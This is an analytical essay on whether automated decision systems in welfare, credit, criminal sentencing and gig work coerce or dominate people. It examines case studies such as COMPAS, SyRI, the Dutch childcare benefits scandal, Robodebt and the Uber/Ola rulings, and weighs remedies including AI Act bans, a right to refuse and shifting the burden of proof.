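Competition protects people less than this suggests, because workers may stay with a client even when leaving is easy. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers do small online tasks and can switch clients within seconds. Yet in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube and colleagues found that the elasticity of labour supply to each client was about 0.1, so a client that cut its pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of its labour. Mechanical Turk is unusual, though, and the study measured reactions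 to pay, not to automated management.

Competition also fails when rivals use the same system. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they all use the same score with the same threshold, the chance is one in five. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary refusal by a single company isn't necessarily morally wrong, but that a widely used system can shut the same people out of opportunities everywhere.

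The option to leave therefore rebuts the charge of domination only if a person can afford to leave and would face different criteria elsewhere. A driver with savings and several apps on his phone may satisfy both conditions. The claimant satisfies neither, because only one agency pays her benefit.

Some critics of republicanism think its idea of domination is too broad, because almost any employer can make a worker's life worse in ways that no court will review. Employers have this power even without software, but AI can increase it. A foreman who wants to change how a thousand people work has to persuade or instruct other managers, some of whom may object. A company that assigns work by algorithm can change the rule for all thousand at once.

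### Pressure from within

Andrea Simoncini, an Italian constitutional lawyer, thinks that complaints about external power overlook a new kind of restriction. Early modern constitutions protected people from kings, and constitutions written after the Second World War also protected them from unjust laws. Both kinds of power restrict people from outside. In *Fundamental Rights and the Rule of Law in the Algorithmic Society* (2021), Simoncini and his colleague Longo argue that technology now restricts people from inside, because it is so convenient that they willingly stop making decisions for themselves.

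Simoncini and Longo think this happens in two ways. A person may ask a system to decide for her, or she may make her own decision with information that a system has selected. In the first case she has consented, so she can't easily claim that anyone violated her freedom. In the second, they write, "there is no apparent coercion", because she trusts what she reads.

Simoncini (2026), in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, calls this "cybernetic power", the ability to govern people as one governs machines, by controlling the flow of information to them. He follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that power in modern societies depends on persuasion as well as force. He thinks existing rights aren't enough. Constitutional freedom of expression, for example, protects people who want to say what they think, but does little to protect them from a system that shapes what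 they think.

As evidence, Simoncini cites an experiment in which 900 people each debated a contentious topic online for five minutes with a person or with GPT-4. He says GPT-4 was 65 per cent more persuasive than a human when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who ran the experiment, made the narrower claim that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time in pairs where it and the human weren't equally persuasive. GPT-4 clearly influenced people, but they could still disagree with it, and many did.

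Simoncini is right that such influence can be hard to resist, and labelling a chatbot as AI seems to do little to weaken it. But "coercion" is too strong a word for it. A coerced person usually knows that someone is forcing her and can say what she would have done otherwise, while a persuaded person still has her options and may be glad of the advice. If all effective influence were coercion, teachers and newspapers would be coercing people too.

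The argument from convenience also leaves out cases in lending or welfare where the organisation chooses to rely on a system. Simoncini and Longo describe people who make that choice themselves. A bank may adopt a score because it saves work, and the loan officer who oversees its use may come to trust it, so the influence that Simoncini describes falls mainly on the overseer. The applicant gains little of that convenience and may never have agreed to rely on the score.

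In Simoncini's own example, a bank director receives a credit score and must ask a superior for permission before departing from it. He risks nothing by agreeing with the score, but disagreeing takes time and might damage his reputation. This is pressure in an ordinary sense, and it comes from the bank's management, which wrote the rule. If the bank threatened to dismiss him for disagreeing, the pressure might even be coercion.

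People don't always yield to such pressure. Allegheny County's call workers, who could consult their own records, sometimes overrode the system even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Simoncini's account fits better where an overseer has only the system's output.

If the overseer gives way, the applicant loses a check on the bank's power, even though nobody has coerced the overseer. Simoncini's argument is therefore most useful for explaining how human control can fail without anyone noticing.

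### How opacity itself takes away freedom

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives a strong reason to doubt the objection's assumption that an explanation can't give anyone an alternative. He defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. If she doesn't know the causes, she doesn't know how to change the result. Opacity therefore takes away some of her control over her own life, even if the system is accurate and fair.

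Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects people for all government jobs. It chooses better candidates than any team of humans or rival algorithm could. Applicants trust it, they can ask for a second assessment by other means, and the government answers for its mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers in its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad. She may have given up her role in the student union to take an extra mathematics course when keeping the role would have helped her more.

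GOV-1 meets nearly every demand that regulators usually make, including a right to challenge the result, but the student still can't plan. Vaassen thinks this also makes her less responsible for how her career turns out, because a person can hardly be responsible for missing a goal she had no way of knowing how to reach.

His argument also helps identify which explanations are worth having. The student needs to know which changes would reliably matter for people like her. Telling her that her application activated node 64879508 in a network would be useless, even if true. Telling her about a pattern that applies to hardly anyone, such as a tiny advantage for certain lawyers without numerals in their Twitter names, would be little better.

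The student also needs the information before she chooses her courses, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act gives people an explanation only after an organisation has made a decision about them. That explanation may help her appeal or apply again, but by then she will already have spent three years studying.

Vaassen's argument weakens the third step of the objection. If the claimant learns that the system counts a specialist's report on her mobility, she can get one, and her payment may rise. The explanation has given her an option she didn't know she had, but it doesn't let her refuse the assessment. If her result depends on her age or diagnosis, the explanation gives her no new option.

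One might answer that explanations only teach people to obey the system more skilfully. In a later paper, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), Danaher argued that algorithmic government can both free and enslave people. It can spare them from facing too many choices, but it can also make them live within its limits to avoid interference. A student who knew GOV-1's criteria might arrange her whole youth around them. She could also decide that the job wasn't worth it and learn the sitar, one of Vaassen's examples of other things a person might want from life. Without the criteria, she can't know what she would give up by making either choice.

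Vredenburgh (2022), in *Freedom at work*, goes further and argues that explanations have value apart from their practical use. People need to understand the institutions central to their lives to work out their own attitude towards them, and they become alienated when AI makes a workplace or labour market hard to understand. The workers in Danaher's warehouse example can collect every item on time without knowing why the next one is where it is. An explanation might fix that problem, though better pay would not.

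An explanation can therefore matter to the claimant even if her payment stays at 900 euros, because it lets her decide whether to accept the criteria, resent them or campaign against them. Vaassen and Vredenburgh show that opacity reduces freedom in its own right, so critics are wrong to dismiss transparency as a courtesy that has no effect on power. But a prisoner who understands his sentence is still in prison, and Vaassen and Vredenburgh don't show that explaining a decision removes the coercion.

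### Who does the coercing

A benefits system wants nothing from the claimant, so if she is being coerced, people must be coercing her through it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this possibility for the rules that developers build into AI systems, such as what a system must refuse to do. They ask whether experts or the people affected should choose these rules. One worry about leaving the choice to experts is that it gives some people illegitimate authority over others. Another is that some people illegitimately coerce others, with the AI only as the means.

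Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the more promising argument for democratic control, but they insist that its supporters still have to establish four things:

- The rules built into an AI system can really coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be illegitimate.
- A democratic procedure could justify the coercion and so make it legitimate.
- Leaving the rules to experts couldn't prevent the illegitimate coercion.

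These conditions are stricter than the four-step objection, which goes straight from a lack of alternatives to a complaint about AI. The claimant's case meets the first fairly well, since she loses her income if she refuses. The second is harder to establish, but Steingrüber and Baum explain how coercion can lack a justification. If everyone knew the right answer to a moral question, those in power could justify a rule by showing that it was correct. But reasonable people disagree about such questions, and about whether they have a single right answer. Supporters of democracy hope to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

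The agency has the same problem. It can explain that its system gives pain half the weight of restricted mobility, but that doesn't show that half is the right weight. Doctors can measure how far the claimant can walk, but they have no special authority on how much money someone should get for pain. Her official may be an excellent judge of medical files and still know no better than anyone else how much pain should count. Someone has to choose the weight, and the claimant can reasonably ask who chose it and by what right.

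A vote wouldn't automatically settle the matter, because disabled people are a minority and other voters may prefer lower taxes. The claimant might have more reason to accept a weight that disabled people had helped to choose, or that a court could strike down, than one that a majority had imposed on her.

Different people and institutions could release her from different parts of her situation. The official can raise the payment but can't waive the assessment. The agency's directors can change the weights or stop using the system. Only the legislature can pay disabled people without assessing them. The company that wrote the software may have chosen some of the weights, but it can't make her accept them unless the agency adopts its product. She will probably be angry with the official, who has the least power of the four.

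The same question arises when a lender refuses a loan, because several parties share responsibility. EU law requires the lender to assess the applicant, the lender chooses which agency's score to buy, and the agency decides what counts towards the score. Lawmakers, lender and agency can each easily blame the others, because none of them alone imposes the whole arrangement on the applicant.

### Which complaints survive

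Suppose the legislature debated the claimant's criteria in public, organisations of disabled people helped to set the weights, and an independent tribunal can raise her payment. The state still coerces her, in the plain sense used in the first step, because she has no acceptable alternative to the assessment. But the state can defend this coercion, and most of Danaher's and Smuha's concerns do not apply. The agency also does not dominate her, because the independent tribunal can overrule it.

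Now suppose the agency bought the weights from a supplier, can change them next month and answers to no tribunal. Her explanation is just as complete and her official just as competent as before. But the state now forces her to live by a rule that nobody has justified to her, and her income depends on the agency's goodwill. Both complaints hold even if the system complies fully with the two principles. The second, about domination, also holds against private companies if people can't afford to leave or would meet the same score elsewhere.

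Simoncini's complaint is still valid as a warning about influence. If the official agreed to 900 euros only because she trusted the system, nobody coerced her, but the claimant didn't get the independent judgement that human control was supposed to provide.

The four-step objection is too broad as it stands, because it would apply equally to a paper form. Whether the AI adds any coercion depends on what happens if the claimant refuses the system but offers to let a doctor and an official assess her without it. If the agency would still stop her payments, it is forcing the system on her as well as the assessment, and it needs a separate justification for that.

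## What happened when opaque systems were imposed on people?

Eric Loomis asked a Wisconsin court to sentence him again without COMPAS, the risk score a judge had consulted before sending him to prison. The state's supreme court refused in 2016. A disabled claimant might similarly ask her benefits agency for a decision by a person who had not seen an automated system's output.

Judges and official inquiries have also examined two Dutch systems for finding benefit fraud, an Australian programme for recovering welfare debts, and the software that Uber and Ola used to manage drivers. In each case it matters what the organisation hid, which person was in charge, how the decision was enforced, and what ended or corrected it.

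### A judge with a secret score

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with three COMPAS scores, all showing a high risk of reoffending. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years. The judge gave him six years in prison and five more under supervision.

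According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including how many times police had arrested him. He could not learn how much each answer counted, because Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS program, treated the weights as a trade secret. The state's lawyers didn't know either. Loomis believed the program counted being male against him, while the state believed it only compared him with other men. The court approved the use of gender without settling who was right.

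Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse to let Northpointe submit a brief about the program, because the court "needed all the help it could get".

The trial judge was free to ignore the score, and the report included a note that risk scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Yet he told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk, and he listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The supreme court accepted his later assurance that the sentence did not depend on COMPAS and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

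The judge may have been right, but nobody can check. A high score could have made him more confident in a sentence he already favoured, much as an AI system's output reassured some of the trainee radiologists. The chief justice added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though an outsider would struggle to tell which a judge had done.

Loomis lost his appeal. For later cases, the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. The written warning it required also had to mention that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

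The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The criticism has merit, because he could hardly challenge a calculation that nobody in the courtroom could describe. But the case is weak evidence that AI coerces people. His own lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

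### A system that the judges could not examine

A Dutch court took secrecy much more seriously in a case about SyRI, a system whose name is short for "system risk indication" in Dutch. SyRI let public authorities combine their records on residents to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The records could cover work, housing, debts, education and much else. The authorities mostly used the system in poor neighbourhoods. Software compared each resident's data with a risk model, then analysts at the social affairs ministry reviewed the matches and sent the authorities a list of people worth investigating.

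The government kept SyRI's model and indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. It also withheld them from the judges, who therefore could not tell whether SyRI applied simple rules or had learned patterns from data. Residents whom the software flagged would normally hear about it only if an investigation followed.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* expresses some disappointment that the court accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need". The court nevertheless found that the legislation did not fairly balance that need against the intrusion into private life, and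 called it "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

Secrecy weakened the Dutch state's case but not Wisconsin's, partly because the burden of proof fell on different parties. Under Article 8, a government must justify intruding on private life, and the Dutch state could not show that its model was sound while refusing to reveal it. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to present clear and convincing evidence that his judge had relied on an improper factor such as his sex.

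The court ruled against SyRI despite the involvement of human analysts. It recognised that a risk report did not itself cut anyone's benefit, but still found that such a report significantly affected a person's private life. Residents could not keep their records out of the system. But the practical consequences seem to have been small, because the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud.

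The ruling ended SyRI, and the government did not appeal. Bouter (2020) is therefore too harsh in calling the victory a sham in practice. But the judges objected to the balance struck in one law and did not forbid the state to profile residents. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between authorities and companies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

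The Dutch tax authority did far more damage with childcare benefits. It paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checked their claims later. During the 2010s it used a model trained on earlier claims to score applications for the risk of error, and for several years the model considered whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official examined the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had picked them. Other parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement, because fraud investigators distrusted their childminding agency.

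The rule that officials applied next ruined families. Suppose a mother received 10,000 euros towards a year's childcare and should have paid another 2,000 herself, but could only prove that she had paid 1,900. The authority would demand the whole 10,000 back, rather than an amount in proportion to the missing 100. It also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of affordable repayment plans. Parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages.

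Parents could appeal, but for years judges agreed with the tax authority. The Netherlands' Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law left no room for a milder approach. It reversed that position in October 2019, after journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had taken up the parents' cause. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report. *Unprecedented Injustice* blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined it 2.75 million euros. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

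Openness would have exposed the discrimination sooner, and readable files would have let parents answer the accusations against them. But the mother who was 100 euros short would still have owed 10,000 euros, even if she had known exactly why the model picked her and an attentive official had read every receipt, because officials and judges enforced the rule knowing its effects.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian programme for recovering welfare debts, ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not need machine learning. Employers tell the tax office how much they have paid each worker over a year or some other period. The Department of Human Services divided that figure by the number of fortnights in that period and compared the average with the income the person had declared while on benefits.

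Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and then claims a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight for the other half. She correctly declares no income while claiming. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, someone earning that average would be entitled to only 50 dollars a fortnight. The department would therefore demand 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars, plus a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owes nothing.

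Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging their income was unlawful as well as inaccurate. One lawyer observes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". Anyone who knew the formula could have found the flaw by hand. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes Professor Peter Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017 but thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

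The formula stayed obscure because officials concealed it, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview. Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. The department did not warn people who confirmed their yearly pay online that it would average that pay over the whole period. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a false account of why that advice no longer applied.

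Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for details. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance division's telephone number off them so that people would have to respond online. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistle-blower's claim that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

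IDM sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is partly true, since an officer who telephoned the woman in the example would soon have learned that she had lost her job. But members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did overrule the system, cancelling debts because averaging could not prove them. The department reworked those debts and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the next person to appeal could not easily cite them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making them available to the public. Its two recommendations on automated decisions call for a clear route to review, plain explanations, rules that outside experts can inspect and a body to audit the systems, but not for a person to approve each decision.

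The department still pursued people who ignored the letters. It took money out of their current benefits, had their tax refunds seized and sent debt collectors. It could also ban people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. The inquiry knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, but the government defended the scheme for nearly three more years. Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged it in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero and so avoided a ruling in her case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice and learned that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging, and the government settled Amato's case soon afterwards.

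In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reports that he found the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

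In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal court. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June a judge approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation for about 125,000 people. That is an average of 3,800 dollars each, up to eleven years after the first demands.

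### Who had to prove the debt

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* argues that Robodebt effectively reversed this rule.

The department treated silence from recipients as proof of a debt. There was a case for asking them first, because they had a duty to declare their income, they knew when they had worked, and a letter costs far less than an investigation. Few people could have objected if the department had treated their answers as one source and checked with employers when nobody replied.

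People had many innocent reasons for not answering, or for answering without proof. Some had moved house and never saw the letter. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department had the legal power to demand the records from employers itself.

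The department also had good reason to expect that most people would not respond, because only about 40 per cent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. If the other 60 per cent of the 866,857 planned reviews had ended in averaging, it would have raised about 520,000 debts without hearing from the person concerned. In practice, by late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging, including some who had responded.

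The reversed burden of proof made the lack of explanation much more harmful. To disprove a debt, a person had to discover that it came from averaging and then find payslips for the right fortnights. The people least able to do this, because of illness, poverty or difficulty with computers, were the most likely to pay money they did not owe.

Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft or false accounting after its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office controlled most of that evidence. In July 2025 the public inquiry into the affair reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

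### Drivers against Uber and Ola

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal put the burden on the companies. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud without telling them exactly what it thought they had done. They sued under the GDPR in Amsterdam because Uber runs its European business from there.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions, because staff at its Kraków office had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. Uber had said too little about what the reviewers knew and did, and the drivers had never had a chance to speak to them. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied, and Uber had to explain the decisions.

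Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in London, won a similar ruling. Ola scored each driver's probability of fraud and kept earnings profiles that influenced who got which rides. The court ordered it to reveal the main factors behind the scores and profiles. Neither company could withhold this kind of information just by calling it a trade secret. The CJEU took a similar position two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

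The drivers' win in court did not end the dispute. In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros because it still had not properly explained the decisions to two of the drivers. An explanation also doesn't reopen a closed account, though a driver could use it to contest the accusation, or could sign up with a competitor in the meantime.

### Weighing the five cases

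| Case | What was hidden | Human in charge | Force behind the decision | What ended or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The weights behind the score | A judge free to ignore it | Prison | Nothing for Loomis; limits and warnings for later cases |
| SyRI | The model, its indicators and often the fact that it had flagged someone | Ministry analysts and fraud investigators | Unavoidable data-matching and possible investigation | A court ruling in 2020 |
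| Dutch childcare benefits | The reasons for suspicion and much of each parent's file | Officials, with judges hearing appeals | Repayment of the full benefit | Public pressure, new case law in 2019 and an inquiry in 2020 |
| Robodebt | The averaging and the legal advice against it | Officials with a much reduced role | Benefit deductions, debt collectors and seized tax refunds | Two court cases in 2019 |
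| Uber and Ola | The reasons for closing accounts, fraud scores and earnings profiles | Reviewers whose influence Uber could not prove | Loss of work | Court orders in 2023 to explain |

The childcare scandal is the best support for the coercion objection. Parents had no acceptable alternative to repaying, and neither an explanation nor a careful official would have freed them from the all-or-nothing rule. But the coercion came from that rule, which officials also applied to parents the model had never selected.

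Robodebt was also coercive, but the department followed neither of the two principles, so the case doesn't show that they leave coercion in place. An honest account of the formula to Cabinet in 2015 might well have stopped the scheme, which is presumably why officials didn't give one. The critics have better evidence from the years after January 2017, when the public knew that the debts were often wrong but the government kept collecting them until it faced defeat in court.

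SyRI counts against the objection because lack of transparency helped to bring down the whole system, as it had brought down the Italian ministry's assignment of teachers a year earlier. The Uber ruling counts against it less strongly, because the drivers obtained a right to reasons but Uber kept the power to close accounts. Loomis's case doesn't settle it either way, because nobody can establish what difference his score made.

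None of the five organisations both explained its system fully and gave a well-informed human real authority over it. The objection's central claim is that coercion would remain even in organisations that do both, so these cases can't test it.

We also can't tell from these five cases how common such abuses are. All five became famous because somebody sued or an official body investigated. Nobody knows how many such systems there are in total, so we can't tell whether five bad ones is an alarming proportion. Other abuses may have gone unrecorded, because people who quietly pay a debt they don't owe leave no court judgment. Three of the five cases come from Dutch courts or a Dutch inquiry, and drivers or residents might have lost in a country without the GDPR or the European Convention.

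The cases also cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of harsh policy without a similar agency that applied the same rule by hand. For Robodebt, the only comparison is a rough one with the department's earlier practice. Officers had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right. Automation let the department begin as many cases in a week as its officers had reviewed in a year.

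## What would limit coercion more directly?

A remedy for coercion or domination must give the person an acceptable alternative, or enable someone outside the organisation to stop or reverse what it does. Explanations and overseers do not meet this requirement by themselves, but most remedies that meet it need them.

### Banning the system

A ban takes the power away altogether. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases, and systems that infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer wants to track a call-centre worker's mood through a webcam, the law already forbids it, so she doesn't have to refuse and risk being punished.

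Some of these bans still depend on human control. Article 5 forbids predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime, but exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. The ban would probably not cover a tool like COMPAS, which counts past arrests and advises a judge.

Others depend on transparency. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a provider didn't intend its system to generate such material, selling it is illegal only if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An authority can't establish that without testing the system and finding out what safeguards the provider uses.

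Bans also tend to arrive late. Smuha's note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, contrasts the prohibited practices with the annexes, which include the list of high-risk uses and which the EU can update over time. Adding the two new bans took an amending law. Legislators also mostly ban what they already agree is intolerable. Credit scoring and benefit assessments remain lawful, and Article 5 would not have stopped Robodebt, whose averaging formula was hardly an AI system.

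### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would restrict far more. They object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. COMPAS is one of their examples. A machine-learned credit score would also fit the definition, but software that applies a welfare agency's existing rules would not.

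They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight particularly consequential systems, and examined each for seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not show what to do. A defendant who is likely to miss his court date might turn up if someone sent him a reminder.
- Developers can seldom measure what they care about. Police records show arrests, not crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge.
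- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and changes to the software can't fix this.
- A proper appeals process eats into the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a rule that licenses any teenager whose predicted accident risk is low enough. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, so families move to richer areas to get their children licensed. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but they don't know what to dispute. Most people would reject this scheme at once, and Wang and colleagues think people accept similar systems elsewhere only because they are used to them.

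They would presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, which stops short of an outright ban. Green would similarly make agencies prove that their oversight works. *AI cannot predict the future*, their plain-language account of the research, mentions 27 questions that campaigners can put to a developer. The presumption would check an organisation's power only if some authority could withhold permission, and that authority would need the developer's data and test results to judge the answers.

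Eight systems chosen for their importance can't show that every such system is flawed. Several of the objections also apply to people. A loan officer who guesses whether an applicant will repay is also predicting an individual's future, but from fewer past cases and without anyone measuring her error rate. A simple points formula like SCHUFA's falls outside the definition if nobody used machine learning to build it, yet it could share most of the seven flaws.

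### A right to refuse

The disabled claimant who faced losing her benefit would gain most directly from a right to have a doctor and an official assess her without the software, though she would still have to accept an assessment. Similarly, most travellers at American airports can decline a face scan at the security checkpoint and have an officer compare their face with their identity document.

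Offering assessment by hand as a second route costs money. Suppose an agency assesses 100,000 people a year, and an assessment by hand takes three hours. If 5 per cent of people ask for one, the agency needs 15,000 hours, or about ten full-time officials. If half ask, it needs about a hundred. The officials also have to keep up their skills, which is hard if they rarely see a case without a score. The right to refuse therefore requires more human control, by officials who can do the whole assessment and not just review the software's answer.

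The organisation may also punish those who refuse. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers reported taking rides they thought unsafe because they feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and endanger their accounts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, even through illness or a strike, by cutting their access to shifts. An organisation could treat people who opt out of automated assessment in the same way, although these examples concern refusing or missing work.

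It could even do so unintentionally. Suppose a bank lets applicants withhold their credit scores, and the applicants fall into four equally large groups with a 2, 6, 12 or 20 per cent chance of defaulting. If nobody shows a score, the bank treats everyone as a 10 per cent risk. The two safest groups can get better terms by showing their scores. The remaining applicants then average 16 per cent, so the third group shows its scores too, and the bank treats anyone who still refuses as a 20 per cent risk. This happens only if applicants know their own scores, so a transparent score makes refusal more expensive.

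A right to refuse suits public benefits better than credit. If the law forbade a bank to draw conclusions from a refusal, the bank would have to find other evidence or charge everyone who refuses the average price. A benefits agency doesn't have this problem, because it owes each claimant whatever the law entitles her to, however risky she is.

### Making the organisation prove its case

Robodebt made people disprove debts they didn't owe. The opposite rule has worked for decades in American credit reporting. If a consumer disputes an entry in her file and the agency can't verify it, normally within 30 days, the agency must delete it. She doesn't need an old payslip or a sympathetic official, because the entry is deleted even if she can't prove it wrong.

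This works for facts such as a late payment. It works less well for forecasts, since nobody can verify that a particular borrower will default. A lender could at most prove that its system is accurate for similar borrowers, and it would need something like Cofone and Strandburg's error profile to do so.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who work through apps such as Uber an unusually strong right to contest decisions. A platform must give written reasons for suspending an account by the day the suspension takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the automated system. A duty to prevent similar decisions would have applied to Robodebt's averaging method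 itself, which Australia's tribunal could not stop by cancelling individual debts.

But the directive shifts the burden of proof only in some disputes. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. An ordinary accusation of fraud doesn't trigger this rule. Courts can still order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, so a worker no longer has to rely on what the platform chooses to tell her.

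Organisations may object that having to prove every disputed decision would make automation pointless, and Wang and colleagues agree that adequate contestability undercuts its efficiency. But some of that apparent efficiency comes from shifting work onto the people affected. Robodebt, for example, looked cheap partly because the people who received its letters had to do the investigating.

### Bargaining over the rules

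A courier can get her account back without changing the rule that closed it, so the directive gives workers some influence as a group. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. Workers must also have a way to contact each other through the platform without the company reading their messages.

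Consultation is a weak check on the company, because a platform can consult and still go ahead. German works councils have had a stronger right since 1972. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

The directive's rules on employment may do more to give workers an acceptable alternative. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the directive presumes people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. An employee with a minimum wage and sick pay can better afford to turn down a dangerous job or look for another one. The freedom to leave is worth very little to people as poor as the roughly 1,000 delivery workers surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux, where most platforms class them as self-employed. Respondents earned less than 4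 euros an hour after expenses, and more than half had gone a whole day in the past year without a proper meal because they couldn't afford one.

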